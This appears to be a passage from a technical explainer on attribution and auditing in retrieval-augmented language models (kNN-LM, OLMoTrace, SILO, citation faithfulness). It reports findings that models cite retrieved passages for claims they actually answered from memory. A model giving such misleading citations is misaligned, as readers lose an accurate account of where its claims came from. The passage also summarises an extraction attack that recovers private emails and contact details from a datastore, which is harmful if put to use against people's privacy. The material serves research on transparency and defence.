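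In one example from the study, the correct answer was that a robot weighs less on Mars than on Earth but has the same "mass", and the system chose "mars". It had retrieved a statement that weight decreases as gravity decreases, but not the one saying that gravity doesn't affect mass. The search was only part of the problem, since the language models in the study also did worse when they had to combine the necessary statements than when they received one statement containing the answer.

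### What happens when retrieval is ideal

Geng and colleagues removed the search problem for two other question sets, as they had for Natural Questions, by putting the questions and their answers in the datastore.

| Questions | Perplexity of the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts, written answers) | 158.26 → 8.15 | 25.14 → 49.85 |
| OpenBookQA (science, multiple choice) | 255.76 → 9.41 | 55.80 → 95.60 |

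They conclude that retrieval errors cannot fully explain the failures, since the system still missed about half of the written answers. The size of λ may explain much of the rest. In the main experiments, λ was 0.1 for Llama-3-8B, whose scores without retrieval match those in the table. If this test used the same value, a unanimous vote would guarantee each correct token a probability of at least 0.1, which corresponds to a perplexity of at most 10. The measured perplexities are just below 10.

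At λ = 0.1, however, even a unanimous vote can overturn the base model's first choice only if that choice leads by less than 1/9 in probability. To write the right answer, the model must rank the correct token first. Multiple-choice scoring instead compares the offered answers after correcting for how probable each one is in general, so a small boost to the right one can be enough. This would explain the gap between 50 and 96 percent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether a kNN-LM can combine facts, particularly since the datastore already held each complete answer.

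### Why the average share misleads

Developers who want one figure for a whole passage may average the retrieval shares of its tokens. Suppose a system writes a four-token name whose first token determines who the person is. The values below are invented, with λ set to 0.25.

| Token | Base model alone | Neighbors alone | Final probability | Retrieval share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 90% |
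| Each of the other three | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 10% |

The datastore supplied 90 percent of the probability of the first token, which fixed the name, and the base model could then complete it. The datastore's average share over all four tokens is 30 percent, which understates its effect on the choice of name. Retrieval raised the probability of the full name from 0.018 to 0.077. The whole increase came from the first token, and retrieval lowered the probability of each of the other three.

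Other ways of combining the shares give very different figures. Under the two-step reading of the mixture, the system chooses each token either by copying a neighbor or by drawing from the base model. The chance that at least one of the four tokens came from a neighbor is then 93 percent, and the chance that all four did is about 0.1 percent. These figures and the 30 percent average are all correct, so anyone reporting one has to state which it is.

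For long passages sampled from the full mixture, the average is even less informative, because it tends toward λ whatever the neighbors contain.

### Reporting decisive tokens and source documents

A better summary gives the share separately for each decisive token, one where a plausible alternative would have changed the claim. Typical cases are the start of a name, a year, a quantity and the word "not". The decisive token can also come later in a name, like the number in "B-17". In another of Geng and colleagues' examples, it was the surname, because the kNN-LM generated "Terry Gilliam" when the correct answer was "Terry Richardson".

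People should mark these tokens before they see the retrieval shares, because otherwise they may choose the ones that make retrieval look important. A program could instead weight each share by how surprising the token was (the negative logarithm of its final probability). For the four-token name, this gives 69 percent instead of 30. But a token can also be surprising because several wordings were possible, so this weighting only roughly picks out the tokens that decided the facts. Shares at decisive tokens may also be low, since many of these tokens are rare names and Nishida and colleagues found that retrieval mainly helps frequent tokens.

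The report should also count the distinct documents behind the decisive tokens. For each document, the developer adds up what its neighbors contributed to the chosen token and divides by that token's final probability. Adding these fractions over all the decisive tokens gives each document a total, and the figure to report is the number of documents that make up 90 percent of the neighbors' combined total. Near-copies should count as one document. (NEST's copied spans are simpler to count, because each comes from a single document.)

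Suppose a system writes "The observatory opened in Bergen in 1911 under Lindqvist", again with λ at 0.25 and invented values.

| Decisive token | Final probability | Retrieval share | Main source among the neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | 0.25 | 70% | An article on this observatory |
| 1911 | 0.19 | 80% | An article on an observatory in Oslo |
| Lindqvist | 0.35 | 14% | No single document |

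The year has the highest retrieval share but the worst support, because its main source is about a different observatory. The director's name came mostly from the base model, so the neighbors don't explain where it came from. Only the location has both a high retrieval share and a source on the right subject. A reader given only links to both articles and the average retrieval share at the decisive tokens, 55 percent, could easily assume that the whole sentence was sourced. The table shows that the year needs checking first and that the director's name may not appear in either article.

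## Judging a claim that output is attributable or auditable

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call "attribution" an overloaded term. Some researchers use it for finding a source that supports an output, and others for finding the training data that influenced it. If a developer linked the sentence about the Bergen observatory to its two source articles and called it attributable, the claim would be true of the year only in the second sense. The article on the Oslo observatory was the main source of the neighbors' vote for "1911", so it influenced the output, but it doesn't support the statement that the Bergen observatory opened that year.

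Retrieved contexts call for a slightly finer division, because "attributable" can stand for any of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The text supports the statement | Readers agree that the statement follows from the text | Whether the system used the text |
| The text resembles the output | A stated measure of similarity, such as shared words | Whether the text supports the statement or had any effect |
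| The text affected the output | Its calculated contribution, or outputs with and without it | Whether the text supports the statement |
| The model learned the content from the text | Models trained with and without the text | Whether the text is true, or even on the same subject |

### Support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual test of whether a source supports a statement. A statement s passes for a source P if an ordinary reader would agree with "According to P, s". Judges first decide whether they can understand the statement in its context, and then whether the source supports it.

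Suppose that in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, a system writes "he was 25 years old". The judges have to evaluate the full meaning, that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. A paragraph saying that he was born in February 1943 and that the album was released in November 1968 supports this, although the reader has to do the subtraction.

The test does not check whether the source is correct or trustworthy, which Rashkin and colleagues want to measure separately. It also does not check how the system produced the statement, so a passage that someone found afterwards can pass as easily as one the system used.

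### Resemblance

A program can find resemblance without any access to the model's calculations. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It works in five steps after the model has finished its response:

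1. Find the longest runs of words in the response that also occur verbatim in the training data.
2. Keep the runs made up of the least common words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each run.
4. Merge runs that overlap, and merge passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25 against the prompt and the response.

The first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average for responses of about 458 tokens. At that length the tool keeps 23 runs, so it can fetch up to 230 passages.

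The search uses an infini-gram index and has no influence on the response. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the documents it finds as causes of the output, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. They expect such documents to be likely influences, but call this a heuristic.

The matches can still help someone find support for an output. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found those words in training documents, which a user could open and read. Many matched documents are less useful. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 on average and the top five at 1.50.

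A missing match doesn't rule out a source either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after renaming its variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower at ranking the true source near the top. Each renamed variable or function breaks the matching text into short fragments that also occur in many other files.

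### Effect, when the model reads the passages

In a kNN-LM, the retrieval share and the deletion test provide evidence of whether retrieved contexts affected a prediction. Most current systems instead put retrieved passages in the prompt and have the model cite them, so there is no separate retrieval vote from which to calculate a share. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such a citation faithful only if the cited passage supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. A model may write that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then cite a retrieved passage that agrees. The citation is correct, but a reader can't tell from the output whether the model relied on the passage.

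Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory when passages are available. They gave each model 800 questions, each with five retrieved passages. When a number or date appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it with a false value throughout the passages and asked again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model now gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded answers that contained neither value, and most that contained both.

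The models were five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The share of claims from memory rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3 percent for the largest, and was 15.7 percent for Llama. In the four largest models, 89 to 100 percent of these claims carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. One model gave 1037 as the year the Seljuk Empire began and cited two passages, although the edited passages gave the date as 1866.

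These rates depend on how believable the false value is. The default edit moved a date by 18 to 40 years. When Abbas and colleagues moved it by only 2 to 5 years, the rate fell from 8.2 to 4.6 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 13.3 to 8.5 percent for the largest. They acknowledge that the test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and it is sensible for a model to reject an impossible date.

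The edits also have to be thorough. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". The unchanged titles roughly doubled the measured rates of unfaithful citation. Wallat and colleagues had reported unfaithful citations in up to 57 percent of cases, but they used a different test. According to Abbas and colleagues, the highest figure came from a condition designed to provoke such citations.

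### Which measures failed

Asking every question twice with edited passages takes a lot of work, so Abbas and colleagues looked for an easier way to detect claims from memory. They scored ten methods on the same claims using AUROC, which is the probability that a method ranks a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the average scores over the six models for some of the methods.

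| Method | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast at the disputed token | How the passages change the model's prediction of the value | 0.79 |
| ConSens | A similar contrast over a longer stretch of text | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | How much removing a passage lowers the claim's probability | 0.61 |
| Entailment check | Whether a passage supports the claim, as judged by another model | 0.51 |
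| TrustMargin | The margin between answers from memory and from the passages | 0.46 |

Entailment checks, TrustMargin and ContextCite did no better than guessing, with ContextCite scoring 0.507 on the one model it was tested on. Yet ContextCite had found the most influential sentences in the *TokenShapley* experiment. The two results are compatible because a passage can raise the probability of an answer the model would have given anyway.

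Abbas and colleagues say entailment checks fail because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. This is a good reason not to rely on such checks in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain the experiment. The edits had removed the original value from the passages. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the 35 claims from memory had its value in the cited passage, compared with 96.5 percent of the cited claims from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checks evidently failed because the entailment models missed changed numbers.

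Even the best method is too inaccurate to use for warnings. If a false warning is as bad as a missed case, warnings do more good than harm only when more than half of them are right, and the highest precision on any model was 45 percent. The scores in the table also assume that the method is given the token to examine. When it had to search through all the numbers in an answer, its AUROC on one model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

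The best method mostly detects whether the model already knew the value, which doesn't show that the model used its memory. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of these. In ordinary use, the passage and the memory usually agree, and either may be enough to produce the answer. Near-copies cause the same difficulty in a deletion test.

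An auditor of a kNN-LM has an easier task, because setting λ to zero shows what the base model would have predicted from the same context. The substitution test also works here. A developer could change "1911" to another year in the stored articles, re-encode the text that follows it, and see whether the output changes.

### Where the model learned something

Evidence about learning is the hardest to get, because it concerns a training process that has already finished. *TRAK* (2023) describes a partial solution called fact tracing, in which researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts and keep only the questions that it answers correctly afterward but not before. Fine-tuning must have caused the improvement on these questions, but finding the abstract responsible takes further tests, such as training again without it. Worledge and colleagues add that methods for tracing influence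 sometimes pick out training texts whose content is unrelated to the output. A text can therefore influence a model without supporting what the model wrote.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist, so that they would know the true source of a response in advance. They then continued training nine models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and variants of them. They asked each model short questions about the articles and used various methods to rank the documents by how likely they were to have supported each response.

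The variants make it harder to succeed by resemblance alone. Some restate an article's facts in other words and count as valid sources. Others, called anti-documents, keep the subject, the names and much of the wording but omit or change the facts needed for the answer. Li and colleagues also disguised the questions, for example by surrounding them with irrelevant text or asking them indirectly.

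The results give Recall@10, the percentage of responses with a valid source among the ten highest-ranked documents. The retrieval column shows the best of eleven standard methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question. SteerFuse combines text similarity with the target model's internal vectors. The trained ranker learned from responses about 80 percent of the articles, and the test used responses about the rest.

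| Type of question | Best retrieval method | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The best retrieval method found a source among its top ten results for little more than a third of responses, and the trained ranker did so for about half. Retrieval by similarity often missed the text that contained the answer, even among a few thousand articles. The ranker's advantage depends on training examples with known sources, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not have.

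Even a correct ranking is only indirect evidence that a model learned from a document. The methods search for documents that support a response, and those documents are the source because the experimenters set up the experiment that way. The training text also appears to have included the anti-documents. If a model learned a changed fact from one of them, the benchmark would still count only the original article and its faithful variants as valid sources. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is not a definitive causal claim about training or generation.

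### Keeping restricted text out of the weights

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding in advance which texts the base model will learn from. SILO, the system in *SILO Language Models*, does this for legal reasons. The version of its 1.3-billion-parameter base model used in the main experiments learned from public-domain text and permissively licensed software. Code and legal text made up 86 percent of this training data. Copyrighted or private text went only into datastores of up to a billion entries, one for each type of test text.

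The table compares perplexity with and without these datastores. For the "In the prompt" column, the system instead put a retrieved block of the same text in the base model's input. Pythia is a model of similar size trained mostly on text with restrictive or unclear licenses.

| Test text | SILO, base model alone | In the prompt | With datastore | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
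| Grant abstracts | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Enron emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the datastore closed about 90 percent of the gap to Pythia. SILO matched or beat Pythia on code, news, emails and clinical notes, but closed only 28 to 75 percent of the gap on the other four types of text. The comparison also favors SILO, because each datastore held text of the same kind as the test and Pythia had no datastore. When Pythia was given one, it did better than SILO.

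SILO's base model could search text unlike anything it had trained on. Using Pythia to encode the contexts improved results only slightly, while using it for the base prediction improved them a lot. Restricting the training data therefore hurt the base model's predictions more than its ability to find useful neighbors.

### What removal guarantees

"SILO Language Models" tests the effect of removing text from a datastore, using the seven Harry Potter novels. For each novel, it compares a datastore that includes the other six with one of the same size that includes none of the series. Average perplexity was 17.4 without a datastore, 12.9 with the other six novels in the datastore and 16.5 with the whole series removed. Removal therefore eliminated 80 percent of the improvement from the datastore.

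The experiment shows how useful the other novels were for predicting the one left out. The guarantee comes from the system's design. A deleted entry cannot affect predictions, and if the base model never saw the text, its weights contain nothing learned from it. After a complete removal, the system therefore makes the same predictions as one that never held the text.

A complete removal takes more than deleting one file:

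- Other copies and long quotations also have to go. A review in the datastore may quote the novel, and so may a court opinion in the base model's training text.
- The developer has to recompute any key whose context included the deleted text. This can affect the beginning of the next document if the program encoded the whole collection as one continuous stream.
- An approximate search index may have learned its clusters and compression from the deleted keys, so it needs rebuilding.
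- If the developer tuned λ or the temperature with the text in the datastore, those settings still reflect it slightly.

Passages placed in the prompt come with the same guarantee if the base model was never trained on them. The original kNN-LM has no such guarantee, because its base model was trained on the whole datastore.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure legal safety. *SILO Language Models* notes that using copyrighted text in its system still requires permission, and that the system can still copy that text into its output. The permissively licensed collection may also contain personal information, because its creators sorted texts by license and did not filter them for privacy.

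### Leakage from the datastore

Even if an owner can withdraw text, it is exposed until they do. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), which introduced RETRO, notes that retrieval makes outputs more transparent but worsens privacy problems because the model can copy stored text directly. The paper suggests keeping private data out of the weights and adding it to the retrieval database when the system is in use.

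Huang and colleagues tested nearly this arrangement with their Enron emails. They assumed an attacker who could request completions and perplexities but could not see the model's internals. The attacker recovered 35 phone numbers, email addresses and web links when the emails were only in the datastore, compared with 28 when they were only in the weights. Perplexity was better with the datastore, at 18.41 instead of 20.63. They conclude that a private datastore is the greater risk, although the attacker recovered slightly more whole emails when they were in the weights.

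The arrangement may still be reasonable for someone who searches only their own emails. Huang and colleagues excluded that case because no outsider can query such a system.

Personal details that a program can recognize are fairly easy to protect. Replacing them in both the datastore and the training text stopped them from leaking, and the best replacement method raised perplexity only from 16.12 to 16.38.

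Huang and colleagues found no comparable protection for whole emails. In one attempt, they filled the datastore with Wikipedia text and encoded the queries with a separate model that had never seen the emails. Recovered emails fell from 561 to 54, but perplexity rose from 21.46 to 31.57. That is worse than the 30.28 of a model with no emails and no datastore, although they call the loss in prediction quality slight.

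Leakage also rose with λ and fell as the number of neighbors increased. Giving a few passages more influence makes a prediction easier to explain but also makes those passages easier to extract. Displaying the neighbors to every user exposes their text directly, so a system with private text should show neighbors only to people who are allowed to read them.

### The record an auditor needs

One of SILO's published examples shows how little a reader can learn from a displayed passage. The test text, from the sixth Harry Potter novel, breaks off after "there had been a mass breakout from", and the next word is "Azkaban". The top neighbor, from the fourth novel, is about a character who was "sent to" the same prison. It resembles the query but doesn't support the statement that there was a breakout. It presumably affected the prediction, but a reader can't tell by how much because the example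 doesn't include the neighbor's weight, λ or the base model's probability.

An auditor who wants to check such a case later needs the following for each generated token:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Versions of the base model and datastore | Repeating the search on the same entries, and listing what the system could have retrieved |
| Search settings: number of neighbors, distance measure, temperature, and index | Getting the same neighbors again, since an exact search may return different ones |
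| Every neighbor, with its entry number, next token, distance and weight | Recomputing the vote, including the neighbors that opposed the chosen token |
| λ for this token | Calculating the retrieval share |
| The base model's probabilities for the chosen token and its strongest rivals | Checking whether retrieval changed the top-ranked token |
| The result without retrieval | Comparing both the next token and a complete answer generated with λ at zero |

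If the system picks tokens at random, the record must also include the random seed. The operator should state separately whether the base model trained on any of the stored text, because no record of a single prediction can show this.

This record is enough to show how a passage affected a token. It also gives an auditor the passages to read, but the auditor still has to judge whether they support the whole statement. To judge a claim about learning, the auditor also needs the base model's training data and, in disputed cases, a model trained without the text.

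The storage is manageable. Each neighbor's entry number and distance take about 12 bytes, and the weights and next tokens can be recovered from the other data. With 1,024 neighbors, that is about 12 kilobytes per token, or 3 megabytes for a continuation of 256 tokens.

Withdrawing a text is harder to reconcile with auditing. If the operator keeps old versions of the datastore so that auditors can repeat a search, those versions still contain the withdrawn text. The operator could instead delete the text and its keys, and keep only the entry numbers, next tokens, distances and weights in the records. An auditor could then still recompute the vote but could no longer read the passage. However, consecutive entries hold consecutive tokens of the original, so anyone with enough records could sort them by entry number and reassemble parts of the text. The operator should therefore replace the entry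 numbers with random labels.
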